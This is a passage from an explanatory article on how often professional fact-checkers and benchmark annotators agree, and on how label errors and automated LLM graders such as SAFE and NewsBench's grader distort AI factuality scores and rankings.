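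Finally, in the paper's most direct but smallest test, the four researchers checked ten statements themselves without looking at any published fact-checks. Both PolitiFact and the *Post* had rated all ten. The researchers all agreed on eight. On the other two, three researchers chose the same verdict and the fourth thought the statement was false but the evidence too ambiguous to say so.

### Giving several fact-checkers the same items

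Researchers can avoid the matching problem by hiring fact-checkers and giving them all the same material. The fact-checkers then use the same scale, can't choose what to check, and have to rate the true items as well as the false ones.

For *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) had three professional fact-checkers research 207 news articles. Facebook's software had selected the articles from posts on the site, favouring those that were about civic or health topics, were spreading widely or seemed likely to be misleading. The fact-checkers classified each article as true, misleading or false, or said they couldn't tell. They also rated it on seven scales related to accuracy, which the researchers averaged.

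All three fact-checkers chose the same category for 49.3% of the articles. Two of the three agreed on another 42.0%, and all three differed on the remaining 8.7%. Fleiss' kappa was 0.38, which is conventionally called "fair". Across pairs of fact-checkers, the mean correlation between their average accuracy ratings was 0.62.

The 49.3% figure is lower than Lim's 64%, but it requires three fact-checkers to agree instead of two. Comparing the studies fairly means counting agreement between pairs. When all three fact-checkers agree, all three pairs match, and when only two agree, one pair in three matches. On average, then, a pair of fact-checkers agreed on 49.3% + (42.0% ÷ 3), or about 63% of the articles, almost the same as in Lim's study.

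The fact-checkers agreed less about politics. The correlation between their accuracy ratings was 0.56 for the 109 political articles and 0.69 for the 98 others. The low overall agreement doesn't seem to be due to the three fact-checkers being unusually inconsistent, because ratings of the same articles by four professional journalists had a mean correlation of 0.67.

Allen and colleagues also asked 1,128 Americans to rate the articles from only the headline and opening lines. Each person rated 20 articles, and half the participants could also see the publisher. The researchers averaged the ratings within groups that had equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. When participants could see the publisher, the average from a group of eight matched the fact-checkers' average about as closely as the fact-checkers matched one another. This comparison somewhat favors the crowd, because the average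 of three fact-checkers' ratings contains less random error than a single fact-checker's rating.

The crowd did much better on the 102 articles on which the fact-checkers were unanimous than on the other 105. A group of 26 people would rate a random true article above a random one that wasn't true 90% to 92% of the time on the unanimous articles and 74% to 78% of the time on the rest, where guessing would get 50%. The crowd's ratings also correctly sorted articles into true and not true about 83% of the time on the unanimous articles and 74% on the rest.

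Some articles seem to be hard for everyone, and fact-checkers' disagreements don't seem to be simply careless mistakes. But the crowd's lower score on disputed articles is partly a result of the scoring method. When the professionals split two to one, the crowd gets no credit for agreeing with the dissenter, who may have been right.

### When the comparison includes an AI system

In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) used the same approach to judge chatbots. Users of X often reply to a post by asking Grok or Perplexity whether it is true. The researchers collected about 1.7 million of these requests from February to September 2025 and compared the chatbots' answers with professional fact-checkers' ratings for a small sample of posts.

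The paper's results changed as the researchers revised it. In the February 2026 version, based on 100 posts, the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. Grok's replies on X agreed with them 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, both significantly lower than the rate among the fact-checkers. Versions of Grok accessed through its API agreed with the fact-checkers more often, at rates not significantly different from the fact-checkers' agreement with one another.

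*Fact-check? True!* (Wack and Warren, 2026), a study of verification requests on X, reports newer figures from the sample, which had grown to 188 posts by September 2026. The three fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time, and Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time. The gap between these rates had shrunk from 9.5 percentage points to 1.4, mostly because the fact-checkers agreed with one another less often than in the first sample. Chance could easily account for a change of that size, since the first sample had only 100 posts.

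The February version made Grok look noticeably worse than a human fact-checker, but the later figures suggest that it agreed with a professional about as much as another professional would. That doesn't make Grok a substitute for a professional, because a chatbot may make the same kind of mistake thousands of times, while human fact-checkers may disagree on different posts and for different reasons. Grok-3 is also an old model by now, so these results are weak evidence of what current systems can do.

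### Why the figures differ

Counted in the same way, the less reassuring results are remarkably similar:

| Source | Items compared | Verdicts available | Same verdict, average pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Press Institute | 150 advertising claims | Accurate or inaccurate | 95–100% |
| Lee and colleagues | 749 matched claims | Each outlet's own labels | 70% |
| Lim | 77 matched statements | Two scales converted to match | 64% |
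| Allen and colleagues | 207 articles | Four categories | 63% |
| Renault and colleagues, February 2026 | 100 posts | Three categories | 64% |
| The same project, September 2026 | 188 posts | Three categories | 59% |

When fact-checkers choose among three or more verdicts, two of them agree about six or seven times in ten. Researchers find near-perfect agreement only after they reduce the choice to accurate or inaccurate, or review the disagreements by hand and judge that most are not real disagreements.

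Both kinds of figure can be right because they apply to different questions. Amazeen's results are somewhat reassuring for readers deciding whether to believe a politician at all, but Lim's and Allen's are more relevant to researchers who want to use "Half True" as a gold label.

Much of the disagreement comes from the middle of the scale. Wack and Warren found this even in an easier task, where two people read 100 of Grok's replies and recorded whether Grok had called the post true or false, given a mixed answer, or declined to judge. The coders only had to identify what Grok had said, not check whether it was true, but they still had trouble deciding when an answer was mixed. They agreed on 84% of all the replies (kappa 0.76) and on 99% of the 72 that both had labelled either true or false.

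Fact-checkers can't always explain how they reach a verdict. In interviews for *Show Me the Work* (2025), several struggled to do so, and one attributed it to "instinct", although they pointed to the evidence when pressed. An experienced editor's instinct may well be good, but another editor can't apply it.

Agreement also depends on which claims are checked. Fact-checking outlets choose statements they expect to be able to settle, and they can drop any that prove too vague. The fact-checkers hired by Allen and colleagues had to rate whatever Facebook's software had picked. They also rated whole articles, so one person might have focused on a misleading headline and another on the accurate story beneath it. Benchmark designers who take claims from published fact-checks will probably get ones that are easier to judge than those who collect posts or chatbot answers at random.

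It is harder to tell how much of the disagreement comes from the fact-checkers and how much from the researchers' methods. Lim had to decide which Pinocchio rating corresponds to "Half True", and Lee and colleagues had to decide whether two claims were the same. Studies that hired people to use one scale avoided both problems, yet they found no more agreement than the others. This suggests that scale conversion and bad matches are not the main reason fact-checkers choose different grades.

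### Whether agreement shows that fact-checkers are right

Some critics question the assumptions behind fact-checkers' grades as well as their consistency. Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, argue that fact-checkers wrongly assume that political facts are unambiguous and need no interpretation. Their objections include fact-checkers giving a single verdict to a statement that contains several facts, and rating predictions before the outcomes are known.

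The dispute over Congress's pay rise supports the objection to combined verdicts. Snopes and PolitiFact agreed about the salaries and the office budgets, but they had to combine the two into one rating and did so differently. Separate verdicts would have removed the disagreement but left readers to decide whether the politician's overall point was fair.

If a senator predicts that a bill will add a trillion dollars to the debt over ten years, a fact-checker can compare the prediction with official forecasts, but a match doesn't make it true. Two outlets that rely on different forecasts may reasonably give it different ratings.

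Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replied that Uscinski and Butler had drawn their examples from a poor sample, which included organisations that didn't check facts regularly or consistently. They had therefore introduced the same kind of selection effect that they accused fact-checkers of. This reply weakens their case that bad practice is common among dedicated fact-checkers. It does less to answer the objection to rating predictions, because that practice would be just as questionable if only the best outlets did it.

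Amazeen also treated agreement between outlets as a sign of accuracy. Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naïve)*, replied that fact-checkers could just as easily agree because they share political biases as because they have all found the truth. Uscinski added that Amazeen had ignored the difference between verifiable facts and contestable claims about what causes political, social and economic events.

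Uscinski is right that agreement can't prove accuracy. It measures reliability, and two fact-checkers who trust the same mistaken news story will agree. Outlets also read one another's work. PolitiFact's article on DMX cited the earlier check by Snopes, so their verdicts weren't independent, although PolitiFact's was firmer.

But shared political bias doesn't explain the evidence very well. If it were the main reason fact-checkers agree, one might expect them to agree most about politics, but Allen and colleagues found the opposite. Their politically balanced crowds also matched the fact-checkers as closely on political articles as on other ones. However, people who preferred the Democratic Party agreed with the fact-checkers more than others did. The correlation alone can't show whether the fact-checkers leaned towards the Democrats or the Democrats in the sample were better at judging these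 particular articles.

In *Anatomy of a Fact Check*, Graves (2017) responded to such critics by watching fact-checkers at work. Graves argues that they have a practical method for assessing political claims, even though political debate is full of value judgements. This is a more promising defence than counting how often they agree, because it directs attention to the evidence behind each verdict. Someone who doubts PolitiFact's rating of the pay-rise claim can look up the salaries and office budgets and decide whether "Mostly False" was fair.

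The distinction between agreement and accuracy matters just as much when one AI system checks another. Wack and Warren asked a Perplexity model to judge posts that Grok had rated true or false. Excluding posts that Perplexity rated mixed or couldn't resolve, the two models agreed 82% of the time, whereas Grok-3 and professional fact-checkers agreed 57.9% of the time. Part of the gap arises because the fact-checkers could also answer "uncertain". But Wack and Warren point out that two models that make the same mistakes will agree more often than they are right.

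## Whether benchmark labels can be trusted

The disagreement among professional fact-checkers suggests an argument against trusting the gold labels in AI benchmarks:

1. Trained fact-checkers often disagree about hard claims.
2. The people who label claims for benchmarks make the same kind of judgement, often with less time and training.
3. Some gold labels are therefore arbitrary, meaning that another competent annotator would have chosen a different one.
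4. A small difference between two systems' scores may therefore mean nothing.

The argument has some force, but much more against some benchmarks than others.

### Many benchmark items are simple facts

The main objection to the first premise is that fact-checkers disagree about ratings, such as whether a politician's statement is half true or mostly false, whereas many benchmark questions ask for specific facts, such as the date Carrie Underwood's album *Cry Pretty* went gold.

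That question comes from SimpleQA, the OpenAI benchmark that SimpleQA Verified is based on. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tried to rule out disagreement by requiring each of the 4,326 questions to have one indisputable answer that would never change. Annotators could ask which city Barack and Michelle Obama met in, but not where they met, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would both be correct. A second annotator answered every question without seeing the first one's answer, and the researchers dropped any question where the two answers didn't match. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) sets similar rules for another collection of short questions. The facts must be permanent or tied to a date, and Wikipedia must support the answer.

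People tend to agree about items like these. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, had two people independently judge whether each of 300 answers to such questions contained a factual error. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.81, compared with 0.38 for the fact-checkers whom Allen and colleagues hired.

To estimate how many bad labels remained in SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues had a third annotator answer 1,000 of the questions. An automated grader marked 56 of these answers wrong. The researchers read all 56 and attributed 15 to grader mistakes and 13 to mistakes by the third annotator. The other 28 revealed problems with the questions or the stored answers, so the researchers estimated an error rate of about 3%. Some of these problems would be hard for any annotator to avoid. For example, History.com and Wikipedia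 give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve.

The error rate is probably higher among the questions that models get wrong. A model that knows the true answer will fail a mislabelled question, so a set of questions chosen because models fail them will contain a higher proportion of bad labels. To build *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) first narrowed SimpleQA to 1,218 questions, partly by favouring difficult ones, and then compared the stored answers with other sources. They removed 101 questions that were ambiguous or had more than one answer, and another 44 because sources gave numbers that differed from the stored answer by more than 5%. Together these made up 12% of the set, four times the earlier estimate. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because a stored answer can be right even if some source contradicts it.

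Haas and colleagues also relaxed how numerical answers are graded. Under the original rules, a model that answered that Edinburgh Castle had 2,111,532 visitors in 2018 was marked wrong because the stored answer was 2,111,578. The new version accepts any number within about 5% of the stored answer.

These repairs raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 54.0 to 58.4. (The score is a kind of average of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly.) That 4.4-point gain is larger than Gemini's 3.3-point lead over the runner-up, GPT-5, on the finished benchmark. GPT-5 would presumably have gained from the repairs too, so they may not have changed the ranking. But comparing one model's score from before the repairs with another's from after them would be misleading.

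*TruthfulQA* (2021), an older set of questions about popular misconceptions, had somewhat more disputed labels. The paper reports that an independent checker disagreed with the label on 7 of 100 questions, and warns that very small differences in model scores could come from the labelling. The differences between models at the time were much larger.

So the objection is fairly convincing for short questions, but not very convincing for benchmarks in which annotators have to compare a statement with a long document or find the errors in a chatbot's essay.

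### Experts also miss errors

The second premise is only partly true. Some benchmark annotators are well trained, and their task is usually easier than a journalist's because they only decide whether the evidence supports a claim.

*Factcheck-Bench* (Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues, 2023) used ten annotators familiar with fact-checking, from master's students to professors. They worked in pairs, first separately and then together until they agreed, and brought in a third person if they couldn't. Software had already suggested how to split each chatbot answer into claims and collected five pieces of evidence for each claim. A short answer still took 15 to 30 minutes, or about two to four minutes per claim. For a third of the claims, the collected evidence wasn't enough, so the annotators had to search for more.

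At the other extreme, some labels involve no annotator. Valjakka and colleagues point out that researchers testing hallucination detectors often use software to compare a chatbot's answer with a short stored one. Suppose the question is which drummer opened a taco restaurant, and the stored answer is "Travis Barker". If the chatbot adds that Barker plays in Blink-182, a strict comparison will count the answer as a hallucination because the stored answer doesn't mention the band. A person checking for factual errors would accept the added detail because it is true.

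More expertise doesn't solve the problem either when the text is long and technical. For *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD students who had published research in fields such as public health and control theory. AI systems wrote long research reports on questions the students had proposed, and each student checked claims from the three reports they felt most confident about.

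The researchers had secretly mixed in claims they already knew to be true or false. About four in five were false, and most of these were real sentences from the reports, altered to include a mistake such as an invented reference or an overly broad conclusion. The experts labelled only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Rejecting them all would have scored about 80%, so the experts must have accepted quite a few false ones.

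In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) found a similar pattern in 541 chatbot answers to medical questions, mostly about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. Medical professionals, students and AI researchers read the answers in sections of roughly a paragraph and flagged errors. On sections read by at least two people, pairs of readers agreed 85% of the time. But alpha was only 0.15, because when readers agreed, it was almost always that a section had no errors. They unanimously flagged six out of 1,741 sections.

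Cecil and Freedman then had GPT-5 look for errors that these readers had missed. They sent 834 doubtful sections to medical experts and, separately, to people with fact-checking experience. The medical experts found errors in about 700, and the fact-checkers in about 630. If these verdicts are right, each of the first readers had caught only about one error in five.

Part of the gap arises because the reviewers sometimes counted missing information and bad citations as errors, while the first readers' instructions left these out. The reviewers also saw comments from GPT-5 and the first readers, and may have been too easily persuaded by some of them. But in 35% of their judgements, the medical experts reported a major error before seeing any comments, so the first readers evidently missed some serious mistakes.

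Annotators miss errors in ordinary news summaries too. For *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025), Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues rechecked 500 summaries that an earlier dataset listed as consistent with their source texts. A language model suggested possible errors, and the researchers judged each suggestion. They found errors in 128 of the 500 summaries.

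The original argument was about fact-checkers who disagree about a rating, usually because they weigh the same facts differently. The medical readers mostly agreed, but only because they had overlooked the same errors.

### Mistaken labels and debatable ones

The third premise treats disputed labels as arbitrary, but some are simply wrong, and researchers can correct those. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, tried to separate the two kinds. They took examples from 14 public benchmarks for verifiers, meaning systems that judge whether a document supports a statement. A language model first discarded statements that were too vague to check, which removed about 42% of the examples. The researchers then assembled a set of 1,749 and looked for suspicious labels in three steps:

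1. Four language models judged every example and explained their reasoning. The researchers kept the 40% of examples on which at least one model disagreed with the label.
2. Another language model, with three different sets of instructions, checked whether the reasoning covered the whole statement, fitted its own verdict and drew sound inferences. Only 344 examples passed all three checks.
3. Two of the researchers read each of the 344 and recorded whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether anything about the case was debatable.

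When neither reader found anything debatable, the example counted as mislabelled if both judged the reasoning correct, and as a model mistake if both judged it wrong. The researchers reviewed some of their disagreements, then classed the remaining examples as ambiguous.

| | Examples | Share of the 344 | Share of all 1,749 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 159 | 46% | 9.1% |
| Mislabelled | 117 | 34% | 6.7% |
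| Model was wrong | 68 | 20% | 3.9% |

In one ambiguous example, the story and the statement use different names for a football club, "United" and "Red Devils". Whether a reader thinks the story supports the statement probably depends on whether they know Manchester United's nickname. Other cases depend on rounding, such as whether 1,000.3 supports a claim of 1,000. The researchers themselves agreed on only 52% of the 344 examples at first.

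So the third premise holds for somewhat more than half of the bad labels. Seo and colleagues stress that the combined figure of 16% applies only to this set. They had already removed the vaguest statements, and nobody systematically checked the examples on which all four models agreed with the label, so any wrong labels among those would remain.

Huang and colleagues audited their own verifier's apparent mistakes in a similar way. On SciFact, a benchmark of scientific claims, the verifier's verdicts matched the labels 84.6% of the time. After examining the disagreements, they put its accuracy at 94.7%. On Factcheck-Bench, the same check raised the figure from 82.0% to 93.0%. If these estimates are right, wrong or debatable labels caused about two thirds of the verifier's apparent mistakes on SciFact and three fifths on Factcheck-Bench. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) also found that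 correcting the labels in four datasets considerably raised models' scores.

Such audits are somewhat one-sided. If researchers recheck only the cases where the verifier disagrees with the label, the verifier's score can rise but never fall. The verifier and the label may both be wrong in other cases, and finding those would lower the score. Huang and colleagues did have people relabel the disputed Factcheck-Bench claims without knowing the source of each verdict, which makes favouritism less likely.

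### What wrong labels do to a score

A defender of benchmarks could accept all this and still reject the fourth premise by arguing that wrong labels lower every system's score equally and so do not change the ranking. Whether that is true depends on the kind of errors in the labels.

Suppose a benchmark has two labels, "supported" and "not supported", and 10% of them are wrong at random. A verifier's expected score is then:

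score = accuracy × 0.9 + (1 − accuracy) × 0.1

If one in ten of a benchmark's labels is wrong, a perfect verifier scores 90%. A verifier that is 95% accurate scores 86%, since it matches the label on nine tenths of the claims it gets right and, by chance, on one tenth of those it gets wrong. The benchmark still ranks the two correctly, but the gap between them shrinks from five points to four. The second verifier also appears to make 14 mistakes per 100 claims, but nine or ten of these are errors in the labels.

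Random label errors can still reverse a close ranking. Suppose two verifiers give the same verdict on 970 of 1,000 claims. Of the other 30, the first gets 20 right and the second gets 10, so the first is truly one percentage point more accurate. If 10% of the labels are wrong, its lead has only about a 2% chance of disappearing or reversing. On a 200-claim benchmark with the same proportions, the chance is about 29%.

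Short questions are a little different because a wrong answer is unlikely to match a wrong label. If 3% of the labels are wrong, a perfect chatbot scores 97%, and one that knows half the answers scores 48.5%. Label errors therefore matter most for high scores. Haas and colleagues report that models with web search answer SimpleQA Verified almost perfectly, and at that level a few wrong labels could decide which model ranks first.

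Label errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous than random ones. Suppose the wrong 10% are all subtle errors that the annotators missed, and that a verifier misses half of these too but gets everything else right:

| | True accuracy | Score if label errors are random | Score if the second verifier shares half of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect verifier | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Second verifier | 95% | 86% | 95% |

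In the last column, the worse verifier wins because it makes the same mistakes as the annotators.

The medical study shows how large this effect can be. Cecil and Freedman first scored GPT-5's error reports against the sections on which all the first readers had agreed. Only 2% of the sections that GPT-5 flagged counted as real errors. The figure was 90% against labels that included the medical experts' verdicts. This second figure overstates GPT-5's precision, because its reports helped decide which sections the experts would review. New runs of the same system did less well. Even so, a hospital that relied on the first labels might have rejected a useful tool.

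Rankings can also change. Seo and colleagues scored nine verifiers before and after correcting the mislabelled examples and removing the ambiguous ones. Scores are macro-F1 out of 100. The four verifiers not shown kept the same rank.

| Verifier | Before | Rank | After | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 1 | 86.0 | 1 |
| MiniCheck | 73.4 | 2 | 81.2 | 5 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 3 | 85.4 | 2 |
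| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 | 4 | 82.9 | 3 |
| R1-Llama3.3 70B | 69.7 | 5 | 81.7 | 4 |

MiniCheck, a small model trained for this task, had come second partly because it matched the labels on the ambiguous examples more often than any other model. It scored 30.9 on those examples, while OpenAI's o1 scored 9.4.

However, the examples were classed as ambiguous only because language models disagreed with their labels. This method largely guaranteed that models would score low on those examples and higher once they were removed. Seo and colleagues left the four models that had picked out the examples out of the ranking, but two of those came from OpenAI and may reason much as o1 does. MiniCheck's fall may therefore be somewhat exaggerated. It had originally led o1 by only 0.7 points, which is too small a gap to mean much with labels like these, while Claude had led MiniCheck by 2.6 points and stayed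 ahead after the corrections.

A system that matches wrong labels unusually often may have learned the benchmark's mistakes. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, examined seven benchmarks, most of which test mathematics or the ability to judge which of several answers is best. They looked for questions on which strong models were marked wrong more often than weak ones, which suggests that the label is wrong. One model, built to score other models' answers, agreed with 78% of the labels they identified as wrong, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have seen the benchmark data during training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark.

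### What to do when annotators disagree

Suppose three annotators read the same claim, and two accept it while the third reports an error. Researchers can deal with this in several ways:

| Remedy | Label for this claim | What the final score hides |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Correct | One annotator reported an error |
| Adjudication | Whatever a further reviewer decides | Another reviewer might have decided differently |
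| Dropping the claim | None | How systems handle claims like this one |
| Keeping all the labels | Two thirds correct, one third wrong | Whether the claim is debatable or somebody slipped |

A majority vote works well when each annotator is usually right. If three people each label a simple fact correctly 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right 97% of the time. But if each has only a 20% chance of noticing an error, as in the medical study, a majority will notice it just 10% of the time, half as often as one annotator working alone. Flagging a claim when even one of the three reports an error would catch 49% of the errors, but it would also raise more false alarms, so someone would have to review the flagged claims.

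Adjudication provides that review, but the reviewers disagree too. When two medical experts reviewed the same section for Cecil and Freedman, they gave the same verdict 81% of the time, and two fact-checkers did so 67% of the time. These sections were doubtful, so agreement would probably be higher on a random sample. Qualified second reviewers can also be hard to find. In a trial run for DeepFact, annotators whose speciality differed even slightly from the report's topic often deferred to the first annotator, which can raise agreement without making the labels more accurate.

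Benchmark builders often drop doubtful items. Peisakhovsky and colleagues dropped 181 of 1,586 summaries because they couldn't decide whether a suggested error was real, and Wang and colleagues discarded cases that a third person couldn't settle. This makes the labels cleaner, but the score then covers an easier set of claims. In the audit by Seo and colleagues, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed on 85% of the cleaned examples but only 69% of the ambiguous ones, so good models often differ on the examples that were removed. People who use chatbots can't avoid questions on which sources conflict. Seo and colleagues did keep the ambiguous examples as a separate set for other researchers to study.

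Keeping all the labels preserves the most information. A system could earn two thirds of a point for accepting the claim in the example and one third for rejecting it. But this makes a perfect score impossible. If one claim in five splits the annotators two to one, the best possible score is 93%, and a reader who doesn't know this will underestimate the system. With only three annotators, a split may also come from one person's carelessness. Cecil and Freedman published the individual judgements from their study but acknowledge that they can't tell mistakes from real disagreement.

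Whichever remedy researchers choose, some labels will still be wrong, and most benchmarks have no good way to fix them later. Land and Bikel complain that developers rarely revisit labels after release and often copy them, mistakes included, into new benchmarks. They found, for example, a stored answer stating that women are expected to lead business meetings in Japan. PolitiFact and Full Fact, by contrast, publish their corrections.

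Huang and colleagues propose a similar process for benchmarks. Each label in DeepFact comes with a written explanation. If a new verifier disagrees with a label, it has to submit its evidence, and an expert or another AI system decides which side has the stronger case. If the challenge succeeds, the researchers update the label before scoring the verifier.

After three rounds of such challenges, the experts' accuracy on the hidden claims had risen from 60.8% to 90.9%. In the first round, the AI's arguments led them to correct their labels on 22% of the claims and misled them on 3%. The original labelling took about two thirds of the experts' time, so the later rounds were fairly quick.

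Experts seem to be better at judging somebody else's evidence than at finding every error themselves. But a mistake that the experts and all the verifiers share will never be challenged, and the labels may gradually shift towards the verdicts with the most persuasive AI-generated arguments. Huang and colleagues plan to have experts recheck the benchmark whenever more than 5% of its verdicts have changed. They also tie every score to a numbered version of the labels, because revising the labels can change the same verifier's score.

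## When a language model does the grading

Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 per claim for human labels on 1,913 claims. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) compares four chatbots' answers about the news, which required verdicts on roughly 190,000 claims. At the same price, human labels would have cost about $1.4 million, and the researchers would need new labels every month because they regularly replace some of the questions. They used an automated grader instead, as most developers of long-answer benchmarks now do. The hallucination rates they publish therefore depend on the grader's mistakes as well as the chatbots'.

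### How SAFE checks a claim

Many automated graders follow the design of SAFE, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes SAFE's steps. Suppose a chatbot writes a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that mentions the film *The Devil's Advocate* and its director, Taylor Hackford.

1. **Splitting.** A language model splits the biography into atomic claims. One of them is that Taylor Hackford directed "the film".
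2. **Adding context.** The model rewrites this claim so that it names the film.
3. **Checking relevance.** The model decides whether the claim has anything to do with the question and drops it if not.
4. **Searching.** The model writes a Google query and reads the results, by default five times for each claim.
5. **Giving a verdict.** The model decides whether the results support the claim.

The automated version of FActScore gets this claim wrong because it checks it only against Flaherty's Wikipedia page, which doesn't name the director. SAFE can find the answer elsewhere, though its third step might discard the claim for being about the film instead of Flaherty. Zhao and colleagues found that SAFE took nearly 29 minutes and cost $0.49 per answer when it ran one step at a time. SAFE is about 20 times cheaper than human annotators, according to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman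 AI system that excels in fact-checking*.

Google DeepMind tested SAFE on about 16,000 facts that people had labelled, and its verdicts matched theirs 72% of the time. The researchers then examined 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE right in 76. They called this "superhuman" performance. The AI researcher Gary Marcus objected that it might only mean "better than an underpaid crowd worker".

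The human labels came from the FActScore study, whose annotators had fact-checking experience but could consult only Wikipedia. SAFE could search the whole web, an advantage unrelated to judgement. In a fairer test by Zhao and colleagues, three people with full internet access labelled 786 facts from biographies, and SAFE matched their majority verdict 84% of the time. The restriction to Wikipedia probably caused some of the earlier disagreement, although the two tests used different samples.

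More searching doesn't necessarily help. Zhao and colleagues built a cheaper grader that checks Wikipedia first and runs a single Google search only if Wikipedia doesn't support the claim. It matched the annotators 89% of the time. Zhao and colleagues suggest that short search extracts often lack context and that SAFE's repeated searches mostly return duplicates.

### What a review of disagreements can show

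SAFE and the annotators agreed on 72 of every 100 facts in Google DeepMind's test. Of the other 28, SAFE was right on roughly 21 and the annotators on 7 at most. The 72 shared verdicts count equally for both, so if the reviewers judged correctly, SAFE was more accurate than these annotators by at least 14 facts in 100.

The review can't show how accurate SAFE was, because nobody rechecked the 72 verdicts. SAFE was 93% accurate if all of them were correct and 83% accurate if ten were wrong.

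Medical statisticians call the practice of rechecking only the disagreements "discrepant resolution". They came across it when comparing new diagnostic tests with older, imperfect ones. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999) recommend also rechecking some of the cases on which the two tests agree. The US Food and Drug Administration also warns about the practice in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests*.

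AI developers still use language models as graders. For the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI had a model with web access look for errors in answers to typical ChatGPT prompts. People independently judged the claims this grader had extracted and agreed with it on 75% of them. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did, which gave the company confidence in the grader.

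The grader and the people disagreed on 25% of claims, a larger share than any of the error rates OpenAI reported for its four models, which ranged from 4.5% to 12.9%. A reader can't tell how far those rates are from the true ones without knowing how many false claims the grader missed and how many true claims it rejected.

### NewsBench

Forum AI, which sells evaluations of AI systems, built NewsBench, and all five authors are affiliated with the company. It has an interest in showing that its experts and graders are reliable, but it published several unfavorable results about them.

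The May 2026 version of NewsBench has 3,135 prompts. About half come from Reddit, social media and forums, and the rest were written by experts or generated to fill gaps. NewsBench scores each answer on the quality of its sources, its political neutrality and its factual accuracy.

Two tiers of experts set the standards. Tier 1 consists of senior journalists, policy experts, intelligence professionals and government leaders. Forum AI interviewed them about how they judge political information and turned their answers into guidelines. Tier 2 consists of subject specialists, who apply the guidelines to individual examples. If the specialists disagree, a Tier 1 expert chooses the gold label.

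To check accuracy, a language model first extracts every claim in the chatbot's answer that might be verifiable. It then keeps only those that make sense on their own, are specific enough to check, contain a single assertion and match what the answer said. Raters see each remaining claim with the question, the full answer and the date the chatbot wrote it.

They mark a claim false only if evidence clearly contradicts it. They count ambiguous claims as true, along with claims on which informed people disagree. FActScore also counts unsupported claims as errors. Applying that rule to Niwa and colleagues' evaluable claims would raise the error rate from 14% to 47%.

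Even with such a simple rule, the experts often disagreed. On a test set of about 300 claims, their alpha was only 0.39. They agreed more about whether an answer was politically neutral (0.72) and about the type of source (0.83). The neutrality raters had a detailed flowchart to follow, which probably helped. If each expert called a fifth of the claims false, an alpha of 0.39 would still correspond to raw agreement of about 80%.

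Wilde and colleagues read the experts' explanations and found that most disagreements were about how strictly to apply the standard. One claim was that most states openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem. Two experts can agree on which governments have complained and still disagree about whether "most" is justified. Counting ambiguous claims as true doesn't solve this, because the experts still have to decide which claims are ambiguous.

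The automated grader combines two OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, and can search the web. Forum AI refined the grader's instructions on about 200 labelled claims outside the test set, with an AI coding agent suggesting changes. On the test set, the grader matched 74% of the gold labels and had a macro-F1 of 0.69. Because 80% of the test claims were true, a grader that accepted every claim would have matched more labels, but its macro-F1 would have been only 0.44.

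The grader's main weakness was rejecting claims that the experts had accepted. Tier 1 fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 of these apparent false alarms and decided that the grader was right or had found a meaningful ambiguity in 60% of them. For example, one answer stated that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. Wilde and colleagues conclude that about 85% of all the grader's rejections were correct or defensible, including those the experts had agreed with from the start.

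This figure is too generous to the grader. Under NewsBench's own rule, an ambiguous claim counts as true, so flagging one is a mistake even if the flag is defensible. The review also covered only claims that the grader had rejected and the experts had accepted, so it could only improve the grader's record.

### False claims and answers with a false claim

NewsBench's factual results for four models, as of May 2026, show how much the unit matters. The last column is calculated from the previous two.

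| Model | Answers with a false claim | Average claims per answer | False-claim rate | Answers with a false claim, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 8.9% | 13.86 | 0.85% | 11.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.6% | 11.47 | 3.07% | 30.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.1% | 17.03 | 4.30% | 52.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 42.9% | 19.00 | 3.62% | 50.4% |

Claude had the highest false-claim rate, but Grok had the most answers with a false claim, so either could rank last depending on the measure used.

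ChatGPT came first on both measures by a wide margin, but the tested version, GPT-5.5, is also part of the grader. A model may be more likely to accept its own mistakes than another model's, and Wilde and colleagues don't report the grader's accuracy separately for each chatbot. ChatGPT did less well on the other scores. Its answers were neutral 75% of the time, compared with 83% for Gemini, and Claude had the best sources despite its high error rate.

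If each claim has the same chance *p* of being false, regardless of the others, the chance that an answer with *n* claims contains at least one false claim is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

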